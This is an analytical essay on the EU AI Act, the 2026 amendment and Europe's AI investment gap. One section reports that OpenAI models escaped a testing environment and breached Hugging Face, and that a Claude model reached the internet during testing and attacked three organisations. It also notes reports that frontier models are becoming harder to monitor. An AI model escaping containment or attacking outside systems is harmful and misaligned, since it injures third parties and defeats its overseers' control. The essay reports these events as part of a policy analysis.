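Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for internal affairs and migration, defended the EU's single AI law in San Francisco in April 2026. "We have one AI Act for 450 million people", he said in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*, whereas the 340 million people in the United States have no federal AI law and live under different state rules. He thought businesses need some rules for their own security. He also admitted that Europe can be slow and inflexible and has to learn flexibility and innovation from the United States.

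One demanding law can take more work than several light ones, so the number of laws is only part of the burden. Whether the AI Act adds to a European start-up's work depends on what the 27 member states would have done without it. The Act saves the company a great deal of legal work if most of them would have passed their own laws, but if most would have done nothing, the company gets uniform rules along with duties it would otherwise not have.

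The comparison with the United States may shift in Europe's favour. Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, reports Virkkunen's view that Americans are reaching the same protections through courts and state law. Brunner said he was "flattered" that California's SB 53 resembles the AI Act. If they are right, American companies will have similar duties spread over many statutes. But SB 53 covers only developers of the largest models, so it adds no duties for a Californian maker of hiring software, while a Dutch competitor will have to comply with a full chapter of the AI Act.

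National authorities can also apply the same EU law differently. In spring 2023 the Italian data protection authority used the GDPR, which covers the whole EU, to force ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks, while the service kept running in the other member states. The AI Act also leaves much to national authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and systems whose provider also made the underlying model, but a small company's hiring software normally falls to a national authority. Signatories of an open letter published by the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works warn that some member states have not passed the laws needed to apply the Act, which leaves gaps in enforcement and legal certainty. Even within the Commission, responsibility for ChatGPT is split, because the service also falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Lena-Maria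 Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the teams enforcing the two laws connect their risk assessments.

Brunner is right that Europe has one AI law, but companies do not yet experience it as one. Industry accepts the principle of a single law. Busch complains about the differing laws of 27 countries, and the founders feared a fragmented market. They object to what the AI law requires, which Brunner's argument does not address.

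### Protection from harmful uses

Human-rights and consumer groups would defend the AI Act even if it did nothing for adoption. In July 2025, six days after the chief executives asked for a two-year delay, a coalition replied with the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations. The signatories valued the Act for its safeguards and its bans on some types of AI, which respond to identified risks to fundamental and consumer rights.

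The case for the rules is strongest where the person at risk has no say in the choice of product. Competition will not correct a bad product there, since the buyer may be content with it. A rejected job applicant can't ask the employer to use different hiring software, and someone wrongly flagged by a police system can't switch to another police force. In a study that Uuk summarises, Martina Prpic of the European Parliament's research service counts bias among the biggest challenges for AI in policing, because the training data may reflect racial and historical prejudices. Brunner, whose field includes AI at the EU's external borders, told Axios that there is "a thin line" between the right to privacy and the pursuit of criminals.

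EU law already forbids discrimination in hiring, and the GDPR restricts purely automated decisions, as critics can point out. But an applicant who suspects bias needs evidence, and any that exists is in the developer's files. The logs and test records required by the AI Act would supply some of it. Europe could instead rely on liability, which makes companies pay for harm afterwards and spares makers of harmless products the paperwork. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), complains that the Commission has neglected AI liability since its term began, and other MEPs have proposed adding liability provisions to the Act. Applicants cannot yet rely on either approach, because the EU has no special liability rules for AI and lawmakers have postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027.

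This argument conflicts less with industry's demands than the open letters suggest. Lawmakers could ease the rules for makers of welding robots without changing anything for hiring software. Civil society groups nevertheless opposed reopening the Act at all, with more than 133 organisations and experts urging the Commission not to. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* later objected that the Commission, the Council and the Parliament had all taken positions that weaken core safeguards, though to different extents. The groups have some reason for caution, because a request to remove duplicate rules can lead to the loss of protections, but refusing any change would also keep duties that protect nobody.

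The EU can also make compliance easier without removing the obligations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a draft template for the Act's fundamental rights assessment, which the Commission plans to turn into an automated online tool. A bank or benefits office would still have to consider whom its system could harm, but it would not need a lawyer to design the format.

### Powerful models and the incidents of summer 2026

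In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both companies had meant to isolate their tests from the outside world.

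Before the incidents, defenders of the rules on systemic risk had argued mostly from forecasts. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei and Artigas (2025) joined other negotiators of the AI Act in asking for a strong code of practice, and told Virkkunen to reject any code that did not protect society from systemic risks. A year later, defenders of the rules could point to actual victims. Virkkunen also used the incidents to answer the charge that the rules age quickly. According to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report, she said lawmakers had anticipated such developments when they required risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring, and that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle. Months earlier, she had argued in Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) that the Act needs no update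 for AI agents because it is technology-neutral.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, within weeks of the disclosures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Virkkunen said they covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel to discuss cases in which developers had lost control of models.

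OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as related by Constantin, reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November the Commission asked for further information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

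It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both breaches happened during tests, so lawyers doubted in October that the Commission could act. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen's statement that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle supports their view.

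The answer matters for Fouquet's claim as well as for the two companies, because EU rules will apply to laboratory work for the first time if the Commission reads the exemption narrowly or lawmakers remove it for the most powerful models. The incidents are a good reason to extend the rules this way, since a model that attacks other organisations during a test does harm before it is sold, but they are no reason to treat a small company's experiments the same way.

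### Von der Leyen's speech and the letter to EU leaders

Because of the incidents, the argument for caution also gained support at the top of the Commission. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen announced talks with the main AI laboratories on how public authorities can help them "pace the frontier". The phrase comes from an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published four days earlier to urge competing laboratories to slow down. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports her reasoning that if the people who develop the technology think it is time to slow down, politicians should think so too. She was relying on the judgement of companies that her own officials were about to question, and those companies did not all agree. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that competition already gives laboratories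 a reason to build safely.

Von der Leyen also said that Europe does not have to develop frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift from 2025, when European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence". The new position fits awkwardly with her insistence elsewhere in the speech that "the fate of Europe must remain in the hands of Europeans" (von der Leyen (2026), in *State of the Union 2026 Address*). But it changes what "AI development" should mean in an argument about regulation. If Europe's gains will come from using AI in hospitals, farms and factories, then a rule that discourages someone from training a giant model does little damage, while one that delays AI in a factory does a lot. Busch's complaints are about factories. The European Commission's summary of the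 speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists advanced manufacturing among the sectors for new AI initiatives, so on this point von der Leyen and her industrial critics want the same thing.

MEPs had mixed reactions. Sceptics pointed out that most of the world's leading AI developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Voss, from the same German party as von der Leyen, thought the speech was not ambitious enough on digital matters.

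In an open letter in November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the European Council, made up of the member states' heads of state and government, to go further. Two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, signed it, as did researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its questions with stronger measures where necessary: its own evaluations of models, fines, and removal from the market. They also want it to check what companies declare about their computing power and test results, since the strictest duties now depend largely on the companies' own statements. They ask the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. Uuk, whose newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, reports that the signatories also expect these measures to benefit European companies. The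 measures could help companies that build on American models or run systems that such models might attack, but the benefit is less obvious for a European company that trains its own large models.

### The complaint that enforcement is too weak

Many supporters of the rules think the Commission barely enforces them. Voss said in the autumn that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times, in an article that Uuk summarises, found that worries about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that a lack of staff and money had hampered enforcement. Industry's campaign has therefore affected the Act's implementation as well as its text.

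The AI Office has more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports these figures from a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen. The Office has requests out to more than 30 companies, so it has hardly more than one safety specialist for each. The 60 outside experts on the scientific panel can advise the Office, but they have other jobs. The staff also have to keep up with advances in AI. An EU action plan on AI and cybersecurity, in a version from the Council of the EU, cites British research suggesting that the length of security tasks AI can complete without help has been doubling in a matter of months.

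Weak enforcement is bad for both supporters and critics of the rules. Companies that comply carefully lose money to competitors that don't, and buyers have no reason to trust that companies are meeting a duty nobody checks. Weak enforcement also makes the rules less predictable, which investors dislike. Part of the remedy, giving regulators more technical staff, would cost businesses nothing. Those regulators could answer start-ups' questions sooner and focus inspections on the products that could do the most harm. But critics of weak enforcement are mainly concerned with a few very large developers, so their complaint does not show that Europe needs more inspections of products such as welding robots.

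### Developers outside Europe, burdens inside it

Industry's best reply to the safety argument is that European manufacturers have to fill in forms because of problems at foreign AI companies. The objection is fair, since Virkkunen herself says that the most capable models come from the United States and China, and the summer's incidents happened at American companies. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, reportedly feared that the Act's requirements were too strict and that legal uncertainty would paralyse European firms, to the benefit of large American ones. An MEP put his remarks to the Commission in *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament, 2024).

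The reply is right about the high-risk chapter and mostly wrong about the chapter on general-purpose models. The duties for models with systemic risk fall on the few companies that train the largest models. If EU supervision makes foreign models safer, European companies that use them get part of the benefit and pay little of the cost. The high-risk duties apply to products that many European companies make, and the breach of Hugging Face is no evidence for or against them. They have to be justified by harms such as those to the rejected applicant and the wrongly flagged traveller. Politicians who cite the incidents in defence of the whole Act are using evidence for the general-purpose chapter to support the high-risk chapter as well.

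The EU can fine foreign developers and, as a last resort, remove a model from its market, but European start-ups that have built products on that model would lose it too. This makes the strongest penalty hard to use and explains why Virkkunen keeps pressing for international rules in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, although Brussels has so far failed to persuade President Trump. If other governments adopted similar duties, developers would have less to gain from avoiding Europe.

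### Artigas's charge

Carme Artigas, who led the negotiations on the AI Act for the member states as Spain's AI minister, told a start-up forum in November 2024 that the claim that the Act kills innovation is an "absolute lie". She argued that European start-ups believe this story, which the United States promotes "to disincentivise investment in Europe and make our start-ups cheaper to buy".

The charge has two parts, and the part about effects is more convincing. Investors act on what they believe about a law, so if enough of them believe that Europe's AI companies have been ruined by regulation, they will offer less for those companies, even for one that makes a spam filter, on which the Act imposes no specific duties. On this view, Fouquet's interviews may cause some of the damage he warns about. Sioli thought the Commission had explained the Act badly and left the impression that it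 was "another GDPR", although it affects only a limited number of companies.

Artigas offered no evidence for the motive. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, agreed that American technology companies have an interest in the story, but he saw a "kernel of truth" in it and worried about real harm to parts of the European industry. An American venture capital firm leads the coalition behind the letter of July 2025, which may support Artigas, but the firm also holds shares in European start-ups and loses money when their value falls. Fouquet, Busch and Mensch are not trying to buy European start-ups cheaply for American companies either. Artigas also has a reputation to protect, having negotiated the law.

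Researchers could test whether investors are deterred by the Act's duties or by what people say about them. If the duties deter investors, investment should fall more for companies with high-risk products, such as hiring or credit software, than for companies whose products face almost no duties. If the talk deters them, investment should fall equally for both groups and recover when investors learn what the Act requires. Clark Parsons, the head of the European Startup Network, described something between the two. He did not blame regulation for companies leaving for San Francisco, but he said that even a light touch "is still regulation in the eyes of the tech community" when the alternative is none at all.

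## The case that capital, market size and energy matter more

Many people who agree that Europe is behind in AI doubt that the AI Act is a major cause. They blame a shortage of funding for growing companies, a market divided along national lines, slow access to electricity, and European customers who are slow to buy AI or buy it from American companies. Europe also missed the internet boom, long before anyone proposed a law on AI.

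Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that American technology companies grew large because they had a unified home market, deep capital markets, bankruptcy laws that let founders try again, and skilled immigrants. Europe is weaker on all four. If she is right, the EU could repeal its digital laws and still have few large technology companies, while the United States could pass similar laws and keep its own. Bradford published before most of the AI Act applied, so her evidence comes from older laws and shows that Europe's lag has other causes, but it doesn't show that the Act is harmless.

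In *The EU's AI Power Play*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Csernatoni (2025) sums up the critics' case against EU rules and rejects it. She argues that fragmented markets, cautious investors and dependence on foreign cloud companies hold Europe back "far more than regulations do", but she doesn't estimate either effect. One of her examples also fits this conclusion poorly. She writes that the United States leads because of state-backed investment and computing power, not looser rules. Yet she describes Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre venture, as a private project that the government supports with guaranteed access to cheap energy and water and with faster land-use permits, which are a form of lighter regulation, though not of AI.

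### Late-stage capital

The European Commission study *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) compares venture capital in Europe and the United States from 2020 to 2025. The last row and the ratios are calculated from its figures.

| | United States | Europe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All venture capital | €1.33 trillion | €252 billion | 5.3 |
| Share that went to AI | 34% | 18% | 1.9 |
| Venture capital for AI | about €452 billion | about €45 billion | 10 |

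Most of the tenfold gap comes from Europe's general shortage of venture capital, which affects biotechnology and online shops as much as AI, so the AI Act cannot explain it. The Act could explain part of the difference in AI's share, but if Europeans had put 34% of their venture capital into AI, the total would still have been about €86 billion, less than a fifth of the American sum. AI's share of European venture capital has risen to 27%, so the Act did not stop investors from moving into AI, although the worldwide share rose faster, to nearly half in early 2025.

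The shortage of capital is worst when a company is growing. EU investors supply most of the money in funding rounds below €10 million, but only 26% in AI deals above €25 million, where most of the capital comes from the United States and Britain. This particularly hurts model developers, because they need huge amounts of computing power before they have much revenue. A company that builds software on someone else's model can get much further on its first few million euros.

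Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, testified about the problem under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026. According to the official transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mistral began with about fifteen people in 2023 and was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026. Venture capital firms own less than 30% of the company. Mensch said he would gladly have taken European venture capital firms as investors, but there were none. As a result, the fund managers' share of the profit goes to the United States, where it can finance the next generation of start-ups. Investors who sit on a company's board can also introduce it to customers, and American investors mostly know American customers.

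Foreign investment does not force a company to move. Mistral took American money and stayed in Paris, and Mensch said it turns down acquisition offers. Foreign capital matters more when investors want to sell their shares and the most likely buyer is an American technology company. Mensch complained that many European founders plan for such a sale from the start.

European industry could fill part of the gap, as ASML did when it invested in Mistral, but established European companies provide only 15% of the venture capital invested in AI in the EU, compared with 25% of EU venture capital overall. Their research is also concentrated in other industries. Buhler (2026) notes in *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* that 11 of the world's 50 largest corporate research budgets are European, with 58% of the spending in the car industry. Volkswagen spent €20 billion on research in 2024, four times as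 much as SAP. Governments in the EU and the United States both spend 0.7% of GDP on research, but American companies spend nearly twice as much as European ones as a share of GDP.

### Twenty-seven sets of company, tax and labour rules

When a start-up hires staff in a second EU country, it usually has to set up a company there, learn the local labour law and find out how the country taxes stock options. Young companies offer these options, which let employees buy shares later at a fixed price, because they can't match the salaries of large companies. Mensch said he had signed hundreds of documents and opened dozens of bank accounts to establish Mistral in about ten European countries.

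The legal cost of opening in a country depends little on the country's size. If Slovenia, with two million people, takes as much legal work as Germany, with more than eighty million, many companies will never open in Slovenia. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association in Brussels, also complains that European companies cannot grow across borders.

European customers are smaller as well. Mensch counted about sixty telecoms operators in Europe and three in the United States, so an American operator that tries out AI can sign a contract big enough to support a young supplier. He says American start-ups sell first to each other and then to these large companies, and that by the time they reach Europe they are big enough to take the market and buy up the few local firms with similar skills.

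Mensch called the lack of a unified market the main burden of doing business in Europe. He also complained about the overlap between the GDPR, copyright law and the AI Act, but Mistral handles it with a compliance team of five among about 1,000 employees. He thought the overlap was worse for newcomers. He said that a founder who sees these rules will be afraid and want to leave for the United States, and that Europe is already losing many entrepreneurs this way. Mensch agrees with Fouquet on that point, although he is the most detailed witness for the view that capital and markets matter more.

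The two views are also closer than they sound, because company, labour and tax laws are rules too. These laws are mostly national, so the EU can remove the differences between countries only by legislating more, for example by creating an optional European company form that start-ups could use in all 27 countries. People who want less regulation from Brussels and people who want a true single market may therefore ask for opposite things, even if both complain about red tape.

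### Electricity and grid connections

Europe has under 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), a Danish news-agency report. Buhler uses a broader measure, data storage, and says the United States hosts 45% of the world's capacity and American companies own more than 70%, including sites abroad. He expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to spend about $720 billion on infrastructure in 2026, mostly for AI.

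In his 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, said European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. That gap matters less to a data centre than to an aluminium smelter, because processors cost so much more than the electricity they use. According to figures in Mensch's testimony, one gigawatt of AI data centres costs about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and electricity makes up about a tenth of that. A competitor who pays half as much for power therefore saves around $500 million a year, or 5% of total costs. One who pays a third as much saves nearly 7%.

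Waiting for a grid connection costs a data centre operator far more than electricity does. By Mensch's estimate, a gigawatt of capacity brings in about $20 billion a year, with a gross margin of $10 billion. If the site opens a year late, the operator loses that year's margin, which would cover ten years of electricity bills. These figures are rounded and depend on the operator selling everything it produces. Even so, Europe should probably worry more about permits and grid connections than about the price per kilowatt-hour.

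A large data centre needs a substation and often a stronger line to the transmission grid. Other users compete for the same capacity, including factories that want to replace gas. Data centres consume 2.7% of the EU's electricity, Csernatoni reports, and analysts expect their use to rise by 28% by 2030. France is unusual in having spare power, nearly nine gigawatts on average according to Mensch. He fears that American companies will claim most of it within two years. European law requires neutral access to the grid, so France can't reserve the surplus for Mistral, which aims to have one gigawatt by 2029. Mistral's current projects are much smaller, such as a 25-megawatt site in Sweden and 80 megawatts planned in France for 2027.

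*AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes special zones with quicker permits, which would attract private investment without much public money. Environmental policy works against this aim. In June 2026, the EU's energy commissioner said that data-centre companies must support clean power and recycle their waste heat (Stan, *EU tells Big Tech*, 2026). By late November the Commission seemed to have softened its position. A leaked draft would leave such commitments voluntary (Euronews, *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments*, 2026).

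### European buyers

Banks lend more readily for a data centre when its operator has multi-year contracts. The American giants can build ahead of demand because their other businesses are profitable, while Mistral has to find customers first. Mensch said European companies do not yet realise how much AI they will use, and that this delay lets American competitors secure power and processors before Europeans can finance a bid.

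Mistral's Arthur Mensch wants governments to help as customers, and noted that public demand makes up nearly half of Europe's GDP. That figure overstates their buying power because it covers all public spending, including pensions and salaries. The Commission usually puts public procurement at about 14% of GDP, which is still a vast market. Public bodies account for roughly 20% of Mistral's software revenue, and French ones for half of that. The company works with Luxembourg's central government on a larger scale than with France's, and Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch* reports that he offered the country as a model.

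Mistral would profit from such a policy, but its two witnesses disagreed about how to pursue it. Mensch told the inquiry that regulating to protect European companies does not work, since American companies have more lobbyists in Brussels and can better afford the extra costs. Minutes later his head of public affairs recommended a European preference in public purchasing, which she admitted was imperfect. Such a preference would help Mistral, but a hospital that had to choose a weaker product would provide worse service. Mensch's forecasts also call for caution, because he put Europe's future spending on AI at about €1 trillion a year in his opening statement and at about €8 trillion later.

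Demand for AI is growing. INSEAD Knowledge's *Europe's Historic Second Chance* cites figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to over 20%. More users may not lead to more European developers, since American cloud companies supply 80% of Europe's digital services, by Mensch's estimate. But the increase is good news for anyone who measures AI development by its use in factories and hospitals, and it happened while the AI Act was coming into force.

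### Countries without an AI Act

If the AI Act were the main reason for Europe's lag, similar countries without such a law should do much better. The United Kingdom is the obvious test because it left the EU's single market at the end of 2020 and has passed no equivalent of the Act.

Britain attracted $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024, more than any EU country, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. The United States attracted $109.1 billion. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, so Britain received about a third as much relative to its size. Google has owned DeepMind, London's best-known AI laboratory, since 2014. Canada and Switzerland also have excellent universities and no AI Act, but neither has produced a rival to the leading American laboratories.

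The comparison shows that a country without an AI Act can still trail the United States by a wide margin, but not that the Act is harmless. Britain has more venture capital than its neighbours, but it also has some of the highest industrial electricity prices in the developed world and has lost free access to the single market. These differences could hide an effect of the Act or create the appearance of one. EU rules also still affect Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR and whose companies must comply with the AI Act when they sell AI in the EU. A stronger test would be whether British and EU companies with similar products diverged after the EU proposed the Act, which a comparison of totals for one year cannot show.

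Since 2023 China has required providers of public chatbots to register their systems and pass a security assessment, yet Chinese AI companies still rank second only to American ones. Strict rules evidently don't prevent success when a country has enough capital, engineers and customers. But China's rules serve different aims from the EU's, and a state that wants its AI companies to win can apply its rules leniently.

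### The sovereignty package and Fouquet's reaction

According to Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (2026), people associated European digital policy mainly with regulation for much of the past decade. On 3 June 2026 the Commission addressed causes other than regulation. It proposed two laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy system. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) says the aim is to reduce dependence on suppliers outside the EU.

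The Chips Act 2.0 would limit permit procedures to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). That would address part of Fouquet's complaint to the Financial Times about slow permits. *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

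Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €200 billion for data centres over the years to 2036, €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for gigafactories (very large computing centres for training models), cloud services and AI, and €2 billion for open-source software. Most of these are targets for money that the Commission hopes to mobilise but does not have. Even if all of it arrives and no items overlap, the total of €422 billion is less than the four American companies are spending in 2026 alone, though part of their money goes to sites in Europe. Money may also not be enough. Kyosovska and Renda (2025), in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, ask whether the Commission has chosen suitable locations and computer designs, or whether it will end up with "cathedrals in the desert", an Italian expression for grand projects without an industry around them.

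Fouquet responded on LinkedIn two days after the announcement. Sterling reports in *ASML CEO says EU Commission should not try to direct 'strategic projects'* that he welcomed most of the package, especially the measures to stimulate demand for European chips and cloud services. He objected to strategic projects directed by the Commission and, according to Techzine, also had doubts about some of the measures to increase supply. His position is consistent, since he wants the EU to help create customers and let companies decide what to build. It also shows that he does not think deregulation is enough.

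### Snabe's industrial AI blueprint

On the day of the package, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as special envoy for industrial AI. His remit includes data centres and semiconductor supply, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. Fouquet supported the choice. Snabe was once co-chief executive of SAP and became chairman of Siemens's supervisory board in 2018, so he comes from the same circle of companies that have campaigned for lighter rules.

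He had planned to report in March 2027 but delivered a first version on 30 November 2026 because AI was advancing so fast. According to B.T., he thinks Europe is far behind the United States and China in developing AI and has 12 to 18 months to gain momentum in using it. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) describes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. One would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. B.T. also mentions a European chip design house and European models for languages, industry and cybersecurity.

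The 15% target is harder to reach than it sounds, because the rest of the world is building too. To triple its share, Europe has to grow three times as fast as the total:

required growth in Europe = (15% ÷ 5%) × growth of world capacity

If world capacity triples by 2030, Europe's must increase ninefold to meet the 15% target. Csernatoni cites a forecast that global demand for data-centre capacity will more than triple by the end of the decade. If so, tripling Europe's capacity, as the Cloud and AI Development Act plans, would not even preserve its current share. The *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for Europe in 2031, sets the same target for a year later. It assumes that Europe decides in 2026 to build, and even then most of the capacity arrives only in 2030 or 2031.

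*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) prioritises guaranteed access to the best foreign models rather than developing a European one, because a successful European model would cost so much. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, reports that the strategy's backers include the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager. They also want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, which would still require data centres.

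The blueprint does not settle whether rules or resources matter more. Of the four conditions Snabe names for success, only targeted financing is about money; the others are simpler rules, better data sharing and certification of AI models. He treats certification as helpful to adoption if it is quick, and Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) lists faster certification among his demands. The blueprint is not binding, as The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) notes, but von der Leyen said the Commission would review the recommendations and act on them, according to B.T.

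### How investors price legal risk

Critics of the AI Act have a good reply to all of this: if legal risk deters investors, as the founders warned in 2025, strict rules can themselves make capital scarce. Suppose a fund expects a medical AI company to be worth €1 billion in five years and wants a return of 20% a year. The most it will pay for the whole company today is:

€1 billion ÷ 1.2⁵ ≈ €402 million

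If the fund expects the legal requirements to delay everything by a year, it divides by 1.2⁶ instead and offers about €335 million, a sixth less. The company loses that sixth even if it spends very little on compliance. It then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, or find investors who worry less about the delay.

Supporters of the capital explanation accept that perceptions of European regulation can put investors off. Csernatoni writes that Europe's reputation for strict rules deters entrepreneurs and venture capitalists, whether or not Europe deserves it. Mensch told the inquiry that some investors believe Europe has already lost because it regulates too much. He thinks Americans spread this story and Europeans have come to believe it. A shortage of capital can therefore result partly from other problems, and public money alone won't fix it if investors still expect low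 returns.

But legal risk is a poor explanation for why European funds are absent from the large rounds. An American fund that buys shares in a Paris company faces the same AI Act as a French fund, yet American and British investors provide most of the late-stage money. European money is absent for other reasons, such as the lack of French pension funds that Mensch described. The Act may still lower the price that every investor offers.

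## What the 2026 amendment changed and what still applies

The EU amended parts of the law in the summer of 2026, which affects how much legal risk investors have to price in. The amendment postpones the most expensive duties and removes some of the overlap that manufacturers complained about. It barely changes the duties for general-purpose models, and it adds a ban. Fouquet's description therefore fits some parts of the current law better than others.

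### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 as one of two "digital omnibus" bills. The other concerns data and privacy law and is still under negotiation. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards for meeting them were late, and so were many national authorities. The Commission wanted the duties to apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose fixed dates instead, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains.

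A fixed date reduces the unpredictability that founders complained about in 2025, because companies can plan hiring around it. But companies now bear the risk that the standards are late again. The Commission has no power to move the deadlines, according to Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026).

Negotiators had expected to finish in late April. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over the AI Act's list of product-safety laws. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

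The preamble of the final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), supports Fouquet by acknowledging "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". However, lawmakers blamed this on late standards and authorities, not on the duties themselves. If they are right, the burden will shrink once the standards arrive, even without further cuts to the law.

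### Longer deadlines

Providers of high-risk systems in the eight sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. For AI in regulated products, the deadline is 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The requirements themselves change much less than the deadlines.

The amendment also clarifies the exemption for products already on the market. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This helps a manufacturer whose product stays the same for ten years much more than a software company that redesigns its product every year, and it gives the software company a reason to put off improvements. It also means that long after 2027, job applicants may still face a program that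 never had to meet the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### A clearer meaning of "safety component"

Under both versions of the law, a component counts as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The 2024 text did not define a safety function, so a cautious company could suspect that much of the AI in its machines had one. Under the amendment, a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only assists users, optimises performance, automates tasks, adds convenience or checks quality is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

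That exception limits the change. Software that sets a conveyor belt's speed optimises performance, but it remains a safety component if a wrong setting could throw a crate at a worker. Siemens's programming agent is still hard to classify, because an error in the code that stops a press could injure someone. The clearest benefit is to manufacturers whose AI only causes inconvenience when it fails, such as a camera that sorts out scratched parts.

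### An emergency stop under the old and the new law

The dispute over product laws ended in a special arrangement for machinery. The arrangement affects products such as an AI vision system that uses a camera above a press in a car-parts factory and triggers an emergency stop when a hand comes too close.

Under the 2024 text, this system is a safety component. It is high-risk if the EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment, which it does for safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is not entirely clear whether this phrase covers models that stop learning before sale. If the press falls into this group, its manufacturer would have had to comply with both laws from August 2027. Machinery law covers whether the press stops reliably and in time. The AI Act adds requirements for logs, documentation, human oversight and training data, which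 in this case should include gloved hands and poor lighting. The manufacturer would also have needed a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. The factory that bought the press would have had its own duties as a deployer.

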